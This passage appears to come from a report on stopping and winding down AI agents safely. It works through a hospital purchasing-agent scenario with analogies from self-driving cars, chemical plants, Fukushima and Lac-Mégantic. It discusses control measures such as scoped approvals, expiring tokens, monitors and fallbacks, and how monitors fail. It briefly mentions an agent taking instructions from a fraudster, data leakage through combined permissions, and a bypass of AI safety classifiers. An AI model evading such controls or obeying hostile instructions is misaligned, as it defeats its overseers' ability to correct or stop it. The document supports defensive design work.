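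Approvals need to be specific. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that manage computer systems, ties each approval to one exact action and makes it expire, so that an agent can't use it for something else. The night pharmacist would approve forty boxes of a named drug from a named supplier, and any change would need a new approval. A tired pharmacist may still approve requests without checking them, though by 2:20 the block on new tasks has at least kept the queue short. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) also points out that a series of harmless-looking steps can together amount to a violation that no single approval reveals.

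Even read-only access carries some risk. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that can leak data because it can both read a database and send email. The hospital should therefore revoke email access before relying on the read-only step. If the model is malfunctioning, its stock reports may also be wrong, so someone should check the shelf stock of any drug that patients can't do without.

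The engineer can skip stages at any point. If the bank confirms at 2:15 that the new supplier's account belongs to a fraudster who has been sending the agent instructions, she should stop the agent immediately.

All of this depends on software that lets her take permissions back. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveyed 21 papers and open-source systems and found few that let users edit or revoke permissions they had granted, although most of the five commercial agents it examined did. The services that receive the agent's requests must also recognise the change, for example by refusing any request that carries an out-of-date version number for the agent's authority.

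### A deadline and an automatic final stop

A timetable sets how long the agent keeps each permission, *t_i*, and a cap limits some of the rates of damage, *r_i*, so the hospital can calculate part of its worst case, the sum of *r_i* × *t_i*, in advance. Suppose the cap allows £3,000 of orders an hour. Between 2:10, when the cap takes effect, and 3:30, when ordering ends, the agent could waste at most £4,000, even if the pharmacist caught no bad orders. Without a deadline, even a strict cap puts no upper limit on the total waste. In this example, the possible waste would pass £20,000 before nine in the morning.

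The deadline has to take effect automatically, because at four o'clock the engineer may be on the phone to the bank or have lost her connection. *SafeHarness* (2026), a security design for agents, issues the agent a token for each tool, with an expiry time and a maximum number of uses, and refuses any call without a valid token. At 2:05 the hospital could replace the agent's ordinary credentials with such tokens. The ordering token would expire at 3:30 and the reading token at 4:00 unless somebody deliberately renewed them. TechTarget similarly recommends that an agent drop into a locked or limited mode when it can no longer reach its control system.

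### Bargaining and drift

Opponents of staging object that every stage gives people a chance to negotiate. At 3:25 the pharmacist, halfway through the list, asks for another half hour. The cap and the approvals may be the only reason nothing bad has happened since 2:10, but the lack of incidents feels like evidence that the agent is fine. The same argument will be just as persuasive at 3:55. By the following week the temporary restrictions may have become the agent's normal way of working, without anyone finding out what went wrong.

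Supporters reply that the hospital can set the limits and times beforehand, as stock exchanges do for trading halts. O'Brien and colleagues recommend setting thresholds in advance, writing down who may decide what, and putting the right to restrict service into customers' contracts. They would automate responses where the threat is well understood and people would be too slow. The hospital's plan could let anyone on duty shorten a stage but require a second person, from outside the pharmacy, to extend one. It could allow only one extension, of 30 minutes, and go straight to the final stop if the agent tries to get around a restriction.

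A fixed order also makes a wind-down much easier to test. If the harness always removes an agent's ten permissions one at a time in the same order, there are only 11 combinations to test, counting the start and the end, instead of 1,024. A removal could still fail and leave the agent with a combination outside the sequence, so the harness should check each removal before making the next, and cut off all of the agent's access if one fails.

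The people who set limits in advance may want to keep the pharmacy running as much as the pharmacist does at 3:25, and may set a generous cap for that reason. Someone with enough access can also issue new tokens at 3:59, so the hospital has to decide who holds that access. But a daytime meeting is a better place to argue about the limits, because nobody there is halfway through an order and the security staff can object.

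The deadline does not ensure that someone will have taken over the restocking by four o'clock. If nobody on the night shift knows how to order from the wholesaler, the wind-down only gives the pharmacy two more hours before the agent stops.

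## The case for a fallback that keeps the function running

The hospital could avoid this by preparing another way to restock before anything goes wrong, since the purchasing agent is only one means of performing that function. With a fallback ready, the engineer would not have to choose between halting restocking and leaving a suspect agent running while somebody arranges a replacement.

### The Simplex architecture

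Control engineers have a standard design for this, called the Simplex architecture. The computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed it in the 1990s so that people could try new control software on a running machine without endangering the machine. It has four parts:

- An advanced controller runs the machine in normal conditions. It performs well, but nobody can prove that it is safe.
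- A simple controller can run the machine less well. Engineers have analysed it thoroughly enough to trust it.
- A monitor keeps measuring the machine's state, such as its speed and position.
- A switching rule gives control to the simple controller while it can still recover the situation.

Before the machine runs, the engineers work out its recoverable states, meaning those from which the simple controller can bring it back to safe operation without breaking a safety limit on the way. While the machine runs, the monitor checks its state at short, regular intervals. The advanced controller stays in charge if nothing it could do before the next check would take the machine outside the recoverable states. Otherwise the simple controller takes over immediately.

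The fallback can take over before anyone works out what is wrong with the advanced controller. A programming error and a poor decision both push the machine towards the edge of the states it can recover from, and the response is the same in either case.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, recommend this general approach for AI. Critical computer systems typically have to fail less than once in a billion demands. Testing alone can't show that, so engineers also rely on a near-complete understanding of how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby think engineers can't feasibly understand machine learning this well, because training shapes the system's behaviour and its inner workings are opaque. They would instead surround the AI with simpler systems that check it or stand in for it, some of them conventional programs that engineers can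 fully analyse. People could then have strong reasons to trust the whole system while assuming very little about the AI.

### How late the switch can come

The switching rule also sets a deadline. Suppose a car is travelling at speed *v* towards a stationary obstacle at distance *d*, and the simple controller can only brake, slowing the car at a steady rate *b*. It needs *v*²/2*b* to stop. The advanced controller might accelerate at up to *a* until the next check, which comes *τ* seconds later. The monitor can therefore leave the advanced controller in charge only if

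*d* ≥ *vτ* + ½*aτ*² + (*v* + *aτ*)²/2*b*

The first two terms are the distance the car could cover before the next check, and the last is the distance it would then need to stop. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with *a* = 2 m/s², *b* = 4 m/s² and a check every half second, they add up to about 65 metres. Once the gap is smaller than that, the simple controller has to take over. If the car could brake twice as hard, the limit would fall to about 38 metres.

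The deadline for switching to the fallback depends on what the fallback can do, how often the monitor checks, and how much could go wrong between checks. The formula doesn't include how likely the advanced controller is to misbehave. If an operator waits past the deadline for better evidence, the fallback may be unable to prevent a crash even if it works perfectly.

The hospital can calculate a deadline the same way. If the wholesaler accepts orders until 5:00 for the morning van, and a pharmacist with a printed list needs 90 minutes to phone them in, the agent has to hand over by 3:30. A script that places the same orders in five minutes would move the deadline to 4:55. The engineer can switch much earlier than that, and with a good fallback she has little reason to wait.

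Switching to the script works for drug orders, because the script can place an order that the agent missed. But the script can't recover a payment already sent to a fraudster, so the harness has to hold every payment to a new supplier until a person has checked it.

### Handing a car back to its driver

Self-driving cars offer the best evidence on fallbacks, because their makers have had to decide in detail what happens when the automation can't go on. The usual aim is a minimal risk condition, which SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary for driving automation, defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that despite the name, the risk doesn't have to be the lowest possible.

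*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) details a handover for automated lane keeping systems, which steer a car within its lane and control its speed, at up to 130 km/h. These systems may operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. The regulation first took effect in January 2021, and UN records list 57 parties to it.

Under the regulation, the fallback is the person in the driver's seat. If the system detects a fault that affects its ability to meet the rules, or an unexpected situation it can't handle, it must immediately ask the driver to take over. Films and other distractions on the car's own screens have to stop. Meanwhile, the car keeps driving. It may slow down but normally may not stop. The request must become more insistent within 4 seconds.

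If the driver still hasn't responded, the system begins a minimum risk manoeuvre at least 10 seconds after the request started. It may begin at once after a severe failure of the system or the car. It switches on the hazard lights and stops the car in the least risky place it can reach, which may be its own lane. It should aim to brake no harder than 4.0 m/s², although it may exceed this very briefly to get the driver's attention, or after a severe failure. Afterwards the car must not move off without manual input, and the driver can't reactivate the system until the engine has been restarted.

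At 130 km/h a car covers about 360 metres in 10 seconds, and then needs about another 160 metres to stop at 4.0 m/s². For an event known in advance, such as the driver's motorway exit, the system has to prompt the driver to take over early enough that the car can still stop before reaching it. If the car holds its speed until it starts braking, the prompt has to come more than half a kilometre ahead.

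The driver is the fallback but is slow to take over, so the automation has to keep driving safely in the meantime. The regulation partly addresses this by requiring the system to check continuously that the driver is available. The system needs at least two separate signs from the past 30 seconds, such as blinking or deliberate head movement. Without them it must warn the driver, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds it must start a handover.

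Simplex hands control to a separate, simpler controller, but the regulation doesn't require one for the minimum risk manoeuvre. The lane keeping system does the braking and steering itself, so a fault in the automation could also affect the manoeuvre meant to make the car safe, and a robotaxi has no driver to correct it.

### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal when a driver in a Nissan hit her and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi struck her, ran over her with a front wheel, and stopped, then pulled forward with her underneath.

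Cruise (2024) released an investigation report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with an attached technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. According to Exponent, the car hit the woman at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) and stopped 1.78 seconds later. It stayed still for less than a tenth of a second, then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), at up to 7.7 mph, while trying to reach a better place to stop.

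The software had made two mistakes. Just before the impact, the laser sensors that the collision system relied on could detect only the woman's raised leg, and the system classified the impact as a side collision. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side collision triggered a milder response, a stop in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not treat its position as valid and drove on.

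Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The fallback ran as designed, but the software had misread the situation. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without investigating.

A much cruder check finally stopped the car. The woman's body was resisting the car's movement, and one wheel had turned by a different amount from the others. This mismatch put the car into a degraded state that made it stop. Otherwise, according to Koopman, it might have continued for up to 100 feet. The check worked without identifying what was under the car, which supports the Simplex preference for simple safeguards, although the stop came too late to prevent serious injury.

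Cruise also had human staff who could watch and assist its cars remotely. They connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that a car should wait briefly for such help after a collision, even if it blocks the road. He suspects that criticism over stranded robotaxis that had held up traffic may have influenced the decision to make the cars clear the lane so quickly.

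On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits. According to Cruise, one reason the DMV gave was that the company had failed to disclose the dragging when they met the morning after the crash. In November Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. NHTSA's *PE23018 Close Resume* (2025), which closed the federal vehicle safety regulator's investigation, quotes Cruise's statement that with the new version the car "would have remained stationary". Cruise had ceased business operations by the time the investigation closed.

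### Waymo in the dark

Stopping in place can also cause trouble. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went out across the city. Fortune (2025) describes videos of Waymo robotaxis that stopped abruptly at dark signals with their hazard lights blinking. Others halted in the middle of intersections, and drivers had to swerve around them.

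The cars had a rule to treat dark signals as four-way stops. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may still ask remote staff to confirm that it is making the safest choice. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but a surge of these requests created a backlog, and the slow replies added to the congestion. The number of successful crossings does not show how many other drivers were stuck behind a car waiting for an answer.

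A fallback that works well for one car can fail when the whole fleet needs it. Suppose the remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and 30 arrive. The backlog grows by 10 a minute, so after an hour 600 requests are waiting and a new one will take half an hour to reach the front of the queue. If only 19 arrived each minute, the staff would keep up, so a company could run for months just below its limit without learning what happens above it.

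The power cut also disrupted mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), which increased the risk that cars would lose all contact with their remote staff. An earthquake or a large fire could also disrupt these networks, when emergency crews need clear streets.

Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, brought them back to their depots in waves, and paused the service. Smart Cities Dive (2025) reports that the company then planned a software update to let cars cross dark intersections "more decisively", better emergency procedures, and new training for first responders. The update could shorten the queue by leaving more decisions at dark intersections to the automation, but that helps only if those decisions are good enough without a person's confirmation.

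Cruise's software update made its cars more likely to stay put, and Waymo's made its cars more likely to keep moving. Both changes make sense because the cars had stopped in different circumstances. After a collision, someone may be under the car, so it should stay still until a person has checked. A car that has stopped in the middle of an intersection without hitting anything should usually get out of the way. A company can write both rules in advance, but the first depends on the car recognising every collision, and the second depends on the car detecting a clear way out.

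Waymo had more trouble in San Francisco during the Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, when some of its cars idled in gridlock until their batteries ran out, and they blocked traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). A safe state has to last, and a car that can wait safely for ten minutes may not be able to wait all evening. The city's mayor, Daniel Lurie, then asked for statewide standards for driverless cars during major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*).

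In November 2026 Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after robotaxis that couldn't get through flooded streets caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). The same week, the DMV barred the company from California's freeways after encounters with construction zones on Highway 101 (KTVU, 2026, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*). The order addressed a different danger from the traffic jams, and removed one permission instead of shutting down the whole service.

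### Fallbacks for AI agents

The hospital could prepare several kinds of fallback, from a restricted version of the same agent to a person with a telephone. They differ mainly in how much they share with the agent they replace.

| Fallback | What happens to the restocking | What it shares with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded profile: a preset, smaller list of permissions | The same agent orders from approved suppliers, up to a cap | The model, the harness and the data it reads |
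| Earlier or weaker model | Another model does the job, perhaps less well | The harness, the data and possibly much of the training |
| Fixed rule, with no AI | A script reorders regular drugs from the wholesaler | The stock records and the ordering system |
| Person with a printed list | A pharmacist checks the shelves and phones in urgent orders | Little except the wholesaler |

A degraded profile is the easiest fallback to prepare, because the harness already controls the agent's permissions. But it leaves the same model placing orders, so it is a poor choice when the model itself may be malfunctioning.

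Developers already use weaker models as fallbacks. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, classifiers diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, as Perez describes. Users could still get an answer, but not from the more dangerous system. This resembles Simplex, with the classifiers as the monitor, but they have to judge what text means, which is harder than measuring a car's speed. Somebody demonstrated a way past the classifiers, and the US government cited this to justify its export-control order. Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the method before it restored access worldwide.

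Operators who fall back on an earlier version also need to know how long the change takes. In its 2022 standard for its own AI systems, Microsoft asks developers to describe a rollback plan and state how long a rollback takes to reach every place the system runs. Perez objects that the standard assumes developers can already roll a system back and doesn't require them to build that ability. The AI Kill Switch Act would at least make the Secretary of Homeland Security consider requiring a backup or an earlier version.

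Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, propose software that separates a function from the AI that performs it. A program would request a capability by name, such as summarising a case, without specifying which model or agent supplies it. The control software would rule out any provider that lacked authorisation or broke another fixed condition, then choose among the rest. If the result failed a check, the software could try again, switch to a fallback, pass the work to a person or stop. A provider could be an ordinary program or a human being, so replacing the AI wouldn't mean rewriting everything that depends on it. Sharma and Shah present this as an architecture for others to refine and don't claim it outperforms existing systems.

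Perez goes further and wants the law to provide for fallbacks that don't depend on AI. They are part of a second layer of his proposed reforms, for when an attempt to stop a system fails. He argues that people should treat failure in complex, tightly connected systems as normal and prepare for it.

For the pharmacy, such a fallback could be a simple script that reorders a drug whenever the stock falls to *uL* + *s*, where *u* is the amount the wards use per day, *L* is the delivery time in days and *s* is a safety margin. If the wards use four boxes a day, delivery takes half a day and the margin is three boxes, the script reorders when five boxes are left. A pharmacist can check that rule by hand, and a tester can try it at every plausible stock level in an afternoon.

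At 2:05 the engineer would revoke the agent's credentials and start the script, which needs a credential of its own that the agent can't use or change. Before ordering anything, the script would have to read the wholesaler's list of the night's orders, because the agent's log may be wrong and the script could otherwise buy everything twice. Payments to the new supplier would wait until the purchasing staff arrived.

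If the wholesaler had run out of a drug, the script couldn't look for another source. It could only flag the shortage and page someone. The hospital would still be better off than after a shutdown with no fallback, because the person who answered would have to find one drug instead of placing the whole night's order.

### When the fallback fails too

A common objection is that fallbacks decay when nobody uses them. The wholesaler changes its product codes or somebody's password expires, and the script stops working months before anyone needs it. Knight Capital's Power Peg shows how dangerous code can become after nine years of disuse, although it was not a fallback.

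The remedy is to use the fallback for real work. If the script does the restocking one night a month, the hospital will usually discover a broken product code within weeks, while the agent is still available to take over. The practice nights also test whether the agent can be switched off without trouble. The script will do the job less well than the agent, and a hospital under pressure may start skipping these nights.

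People who serve as the fallback need practice too. On the night of the Cruise crash, staff abandoned the company's written procedure for major incidents because, according to one employee, it was "too manually intensive". The remote assistants could see and hear that the car had hit someone, but the company classed the crash as minor until 11:31 p.m., two hours after it happened. A bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors ever did. He recommends regular practice and notes that the investigation report doesn't mention any.

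Cruise's staff seem to have struggled with a procedure they hadn't rehearsed, but automation could also make people lose skills they once had. If the agent does all the ordering for two years, newly hired pharmacists may never learn how, and their experienced colleagues may forget which substitute to ask for when a drug runs out. UN Regulation 157 doesn't solve this problem for drivers, because blinking and head movements show that somebody is awake in the driver's seat, but not that they can still drive well in the rain after months of letting the car do it. The hospital could have pharmacists place a night's orders by hand a few times a year, though the agent would then save less labour.

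A more serious objection is that the fault that disables the AI may also disable the fallback. Suppose the agent fails on one night in 100, and so does the script. If the failures are independent, both will fail on one night in 10,000. But if one in ten of the agent's failures has a cause that also stops the script, such as a crash of the stock database, both will fail on about one night in 900. Improving the script would then barely help, because the shared cause accounts for most of the double failures.

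The Cruise car had this weakness. Its software chose and carried out the pullover based on the same misreading of the collision, and a faulty map made things worse. An earlier version of a model may likewise have learned the same bad behaviour from similar training, which is why the company in O'Brien and colleagues' scenario held back its older models until it had tested them. Even the script reads the same stock records as the agent, so a wrong count could cause errors in both, though a pharmacist who checked the shelves would notice it.

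The monitor can have the same fault as the system it checks. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) warns that machine learning components have significant error rates, and that a detector meant to recognise unfamiliar or unsuitable conditions will also make errors if it relies on machine learning. For example, one system for telling bears from dogs had learned to treat snow in the background as evidence of a bear. A monitor trained on the same pictures could easily miss that mistake.

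Bloomfield and Rushby accept that this is hard to avoid when a guard has to perceive its surroundings. A self-driving car has to detect other vehicles to avoid them, and that usually takes AI. They suggest several layers of guards, built in different ways, with simpler systems monitoring the AI-based ones and conventional programs at the bottom. The purchasing agent's monitor has an easier task, because much of what it needs to check is a number or a name. It can compare a payee with a list of approved suppliers, or a total with a spending cap, without interpreting anything. The agent's designers also have to consider that attackers might trigger the switch on purpose to reach the weaker system.

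Some functions have no simple version. A script can reorder paracetamol, but it can't negotiate with an unfamiliar supplier during a national shortage, and a night pharmacist may not have time to. If the work can wait until morning, the hospital can stop the agent without a fallback. If the work can't wait and nobody else can do it, the hospital has let itself depend on an agent it can't safely switch off. It should have kept enough people able to do the job before it gave the job to the agent.

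## Whether the stopped state is safe: process plants, reactors and trains

Switching an agent off is safe only if nothing dangerous happens afterwards while it is left unattended. A stopped escalator is safe because its steps stay where they are, but some other machines become more dangerous once they stop, a few of them within the hour. People who favour immediate stops tend to overlook this danger, but the operators of chemical plants, nuclear reactors and freight trains have long and sometimes terrible experience of it.

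### How a chemical plant comes down

Cutting the power to a pressurized vessel of hot, reacting liquid stops the stirrer and the cooling pump, but the reaction may carry on, and the temperature can climb until the vessel bursts. Perez explains that designers therefore work out the order of a shutdown in advance and build it into several layers of protection, each covering failures that the others may miss.

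The ordinary control system acts first, adjusting valves all day to keep temperature and pressure near their targets. If the pressure drifts too high, an alarm alerts an operator. If the operator doesn't fix the problem, the trip system closes the feed valves and takes the plant to a defined safe state. If the pressure still rises, a relief valve opens and vents the vessel, and walls or basins around the equipment contain any spills.

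The alarm layer works only if someone reads the alarm correctly. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, high-pressure alarms began at 2:51 a.m. The operators blamed a familiar problem with condensate in the vent pipes, but the real cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical. Its release killed four workers.

Trips also vary in how much they shut down. The smallest stops a single pump or heater. A larger one halts production in a whole unit but leaves the cooling water and instruments on. A full emergency shutdown isolates the plant, often vents its gas to a flare, and cuts power to anything that might ignite a leak. Even then, the fire pumps and emergency lighting stay on.

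American law makes the same allowance. A federal court can halt work that poses an imminent danger, but its order can't keep out the people needed to shut the operation down "in a safe and orderly manner". Federal rules require process plants to have shutdown procedures that assign emergency shutdowns to qualified operators. When the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, it let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing. The law on AI is much vaguer. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found that only seven contain binding requirements about stopping. None fully explains what operators must preserve after a stop or when the system may run again.

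### Trip systems and IEC 61511

The IEC 61511 standard requires designers to start by analyzing what could go wrong. For each trip, they must specify what triggers it, how quickly it must act, and what the safe state is. They must also look for states that are safe separately but dangerous together. For example, if five units trip at once and all vent to a flare built for two, they overload the flare even though each trip worked correctly.

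The standard then grades each trip by how often it may fail when needed. At safety integrity level 1, it may fail no more than one time in 10. Each higher level cuts that limit by a factor of ten, to one in 1,000 at level 3. Operators must also test the trips at set intervals, because a valve that has stood open for a year may have stuck without anyone knowing.

Sensors and valves break, and a plant that shut down for every broken part would shut down often. IEC 61511 therefore lets a plant keep running with a protective device out of service, provided the operators take compensating measures that reduce the risk enough in the meantime, such as running at lower pressure or posting someone at a separate gauge who can trip the plant by hand. They must decide beforehand how long this may last. If they can't keep the process safe this way, they have to shut it down.

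Spare sensors make these repairs easier. Designers often fit three and have the plant trip when any two indicate an emergency. If each sensor independently has a probability *p* of missing a real emergency, this arrangement misses it with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³. The table assumes that *p* is 1 in 100 and that each sensor's probability of raising a false alarm is the same.

| Arrangement | Misses a real emergency | Trips for no reason |
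|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Two out of three | About 1 in 3,400 | About 1 in 3,400 |
| One out of two | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 50 |
| Two out of two | About 1 in 50 | 1 in 10,000 |

When one of the three sensors breaks, the operators can count it as a vote to shut the plant down. Either of the other two can then trigger a shutdown alone, which catches more emergencies but makes a needless shutdown nearly seventy times as likely. They can instead ignore the broken sensor and require the other two to agree. The plant then keeps running, but the sensors have a 1 in 50 chance of missing an emergency.

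The time limit keeps that second choice tolerable. If the plant runs on two out of two for three days a year while it waits for repairs, its average chance of missing an emergency rises only to about 1 in 2,200. If the repair takes three months, the chance rises to about 1 in 190.

The hospital could write a similar rule for the purchasing agent's monitor. If the monitor failed, the agent could keep ordering from approved suppliers for two hours while a pharmacist checked each order. It would then stop if nobody had repaired the monitor.

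### Accidents during shutdown and restart

A needless trip adds risk because the plant has to stop and restart. The Chemical Safety Board, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, considers both significantly more hazardous than normal running. Crews carry out many unusual steps, follow procedures they seldom use, and often manually control systems that are normally automatic.

The statistics on startups and shutdowns are rough. The Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Investigations of Incidents during Startups and Shutdowns* cites an industry finding that incidents happen five times more often during startup than in normal operation, but this covers only startups and rests on a 1992 source. It also cites a 2010 study that traced half of refinery incidents to startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. The pattern looks weaker in the agency's own early cases. In September 2005 the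 Chemical Safety Board (2005) counted three startups of continuous processes among the 38 significant incidents it had investigated since 1998, though those three killed 22 people and injured more than 170. None of these figures separates emergency trips from planned shutdowns, so they can't show that sudden stops are more dangerous. They do suggest that a false alarm that stops a plant adds risk, since the crew has to get through a shutdown and then a startup. EPA's *Risk of Chemical Accidents During Process Startup* (2021) also warns about startups.

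One of the worst recent shutdown accidents happened during a slow, scheduled shutdown. In April 2018 the Husky refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, was closing its catalytic cracking unit for maintenance. Such a unit breaks heavy oil into lighter products with a hot powdered catalyst, which circulates between a reactor, where it meets oil vapour, and a regenerator, where air burns carbon off it. Because the two vessels are connected, the air and flammable vapour can mix and explode.

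Refineries normally keep air and hydrocarbons apart during a shutdown by feeding steam into the reactor until its pressure is higher than on either side. According to the Chemical Safety Board's *FCC Unit Explosion and Asphalt Fire at Husky Superior Refinery* (2022), Husky's written procedure called for the opposite, with the regenerator at the higher pressure. That left only the catalyst valves to hold back the air, and one of them had worn away over five years. Operators closed it properly, but air still got through, and oxygen collected in two vessels downstream, which exploded at 9:58 a.m. on 26 April.

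The blast threw metal up to 1,200 feet (about 370 metres). One piece punctured a tank of hot asphalt, and about 17,000 barrels spread through the refinery and caught fire two hours later. Thirty-six workers sought medical attention, and the damage came to about $550 million. The city evacuated 2,507 residents, partly because the refinery also stored hydrofluoric acid, which is highly toxic. The acid tank was closer to the explosion than the asphalt tank was, but by chance the debris missed it.

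This accident weakens the case for a staged wind-down. The operators had time and a written plan, but the plan was wrong, and nobody had given it a technical review for at least 25 years. A fixed order of steps leaves fewer intermediate states to check, but somebody still has to check them. The hospital could make a similar mistake on a small scale if its plan revoked the purchasing agent's permission to cancel orders before its permission to place them. The agent could then place a mistaken order and be unable to cancel it.

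Equipment can also become dangerous weeks after it stops. At the First Chemical Corporation in Pascagoula, Mississippi, workers shut down a distillation column with 1,200 gallons (about 4,500 litres) of a dye ingredient still inside. They thought they had isolated the column, but steam leaked through hand-operated valves and heated the liquid. The column exploded five weeks later, in October 2002, and injured three people. The Chemical Safety Board now advises companies to keep measuring temperature and pressure in equipment on standby and to decide in advance when to empty it.

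### Decay heat and Fukushima

When a nuclear reactor trips, or shuts down rapidly, control rods that absorb neutrons go into the core and end the chain reaction within seconds. But the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive, and operators cannot switch off the heat they give off as they decay.

Just after shutdown, this decay heat is roughly 7% of the power the reactor was running at, according to the Engineering Library's *Decay Heat*. It falls to about 2% within an hour and 1% within a day. *Behavior of Spent LWR Fuel Decay Heat* (Yoshida, 2011) gives slightly lower figures, with decay heat at 6.5% at shutdown, a tenth of that after eight hours and a hundredth after about four months.

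A day after shutdown, a reactor that had been producing 1,000 megawatts of heat would still be producing one per cent of that, or 10 megawatts. That is enough to boil away about 380 tonnes of water every 24 hours, and if nobody replaces the water, the fuel eventually melts. Operators therefore aim for "cold shutdown", which TEPCO's *Understanding the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident* defines as keeping the reactor's water below 100°C. TEPCO, which ran the plant, blames the accident on the failure to cool the reactors.

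At 2:46 p.m. on 11 March 2011, an earthquake struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and the three running reactors shut down automatically. The shaking cut the plant off from the grid, but emergency diesel generators started within about a minute. According to the National Research Council's *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident* (2014), cooling was working normally when the tsunami reached the plant 41 minutes after the earthquake. The water ruined pumps, batteries, electrical panels and all but one of the generators the plant was relying on.

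How long each reactor went without fuel damage depended on what cooling it had left. Unit 1 lost all power within an hour, and its fuel was probably being damaged four to seven hours after the earthquake. Unit 3 still had a working battery and ran two cooling systems in turn for about 36 hours before damage began. In Unit 2, one cooling system seems to have run for about 70 hours, and the damage came at 75 to 85 hours. Hydrogen explosions at the plant made repairs harder. Outside power didn't return to Units 1 and 2 until 20 March, or to Unit 3 until 22 March.

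Tripping the reactors was the right decision despite the accident, because they would have overheated much faster with their chain reactions still going. The trip gave the staff some hours to arrange cooling, but their emergency procedures assumed that the control-room instruments would have power. The staff had to read the manuals by flashlight and wire car batteries to the instruments. A newly tripped reactor is not yet in a safe state, because it can't stay safe without further action.

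The earthquake that triggered the trip also cut the grid connection and caused the tsunami. A shared cause like this can disable a system and its fallback together. At the hospital, a break-in by hackers could do the same.

### Lac-Mégantic

At Fukushima, shutting down the reactors did no harm in itself. In Quebec two years later, shutting down a train's engine removed the protection that was keeping the train in place.

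At about 10:50 p.m. on 5 July 2013, a driver working alone parked a train with 72 tank cars of crude oil on a slope at Nantes, about seven miles (11.6 km) uphill from the town of Lac-Mégantic. A parked train can be held by hand brakes, which work mechanically, or by air brakes, which need a running locomotive to supply air. The driver set seven hand brakes and left the lead locomotive idling so that its air brakes would hold too. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary* concludes that he would have needed to set at least 17 hand brakes, and possibly as many as 26, to hold the train without air brakes. The rules required him to test whether the hand brakes could hold the train on their own, but he did the test with the locomotives' air brakes still on, so the train did not move and seemed secure.

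Later that evening the idling locomotive caught fire. Firefighters cut off its fuel, which put the fire out, and switched off its electrical breakers, as the railway's instructions directed. The railway sent a track foreman who had no background in running locomotives. He and the firefighters discussed the train with the railway's traffic controller and then left.

No locomotive was now running, so the air brakes slowly lost pressure. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada, the train began to roll about 59 minutes after it was again left unattended. It reached 65 mph (105 km/h) and derailed near the centre of Lac-Mégantic at about 1:15 a.m. Roughly six million litres of oil spilled, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

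A fail-safe that responds to a sudden loss may miss a gradual one. Each train car's automatic brakes come on when the pressure drops in the pipe that runs along the train. But the air was leaking at only about one pound per square inch a minute, too slowly to set them off.

The firefighters had good reason to shut the engine down. Under the rules, it played no part in holding the train, because nobody was allowed to depend on the air brakes. The train depended on the engine only because of how the driver had parked that night, and nobody at the scene realised this. The wreck wasn't stable either. The locomotives broke away and stopped on a rising stretch of track beyond the town. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054* records that about an hour and a half later, the front group rolled back towards the town, hit the other locomotives and pushed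 them a further 106 feet (32 metres).

Canada's transport ministry responded with an emergency directive that, among other things, barred railways from leaving trains with loaded tank cars of dangerous goods unattended on a main track. Perez points out that the new rules covered how to hold a train in place after it has stopped but did not address the decision to stop it.

### What a stopped agent leaves behind

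Even if no tasks continue elsewhere after an agent is stopped, the work it leaves behind can get worse when nobody attends to it. The engineer at the hospital might find four kinds of unfinished work at 2 a.m.

| What the agent leaves | In the hospital | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| A half-finished change | It has marked a drug as ordered but hasn't sent the order | Staff think the drug is on its way, and nobody orders it |
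| An open commitment | The wholesaler has asked whether to send a substitute, and wants an answer by 4:00 | The order lapses |
| A temporary setting | It has muted the low-stock alarms while it restocks | The alarms stay silent as stocks run down |
| A process it was regulating | It was replacing drugs as the wards used them | Some drugs run out |

The last of these most resembles decay heat, because the wards keep using drugs whether or not the agent is running. The danger is greater when an agent controls something physical, such as a vaccine freezer. Perez imagines an agent that manages a country's electricity and takes power away from the desalination plants that supply its drinking water. Stopping the agent would not restart the plants immediately, and people would be short of water for days.

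The muted alarms are more like the locomotive at Nantes. The agent has taken on the job of watching for shortages while the alarms are off. No description of the agent mentions this job, so an engineer who consulted only its official duties would miss it.

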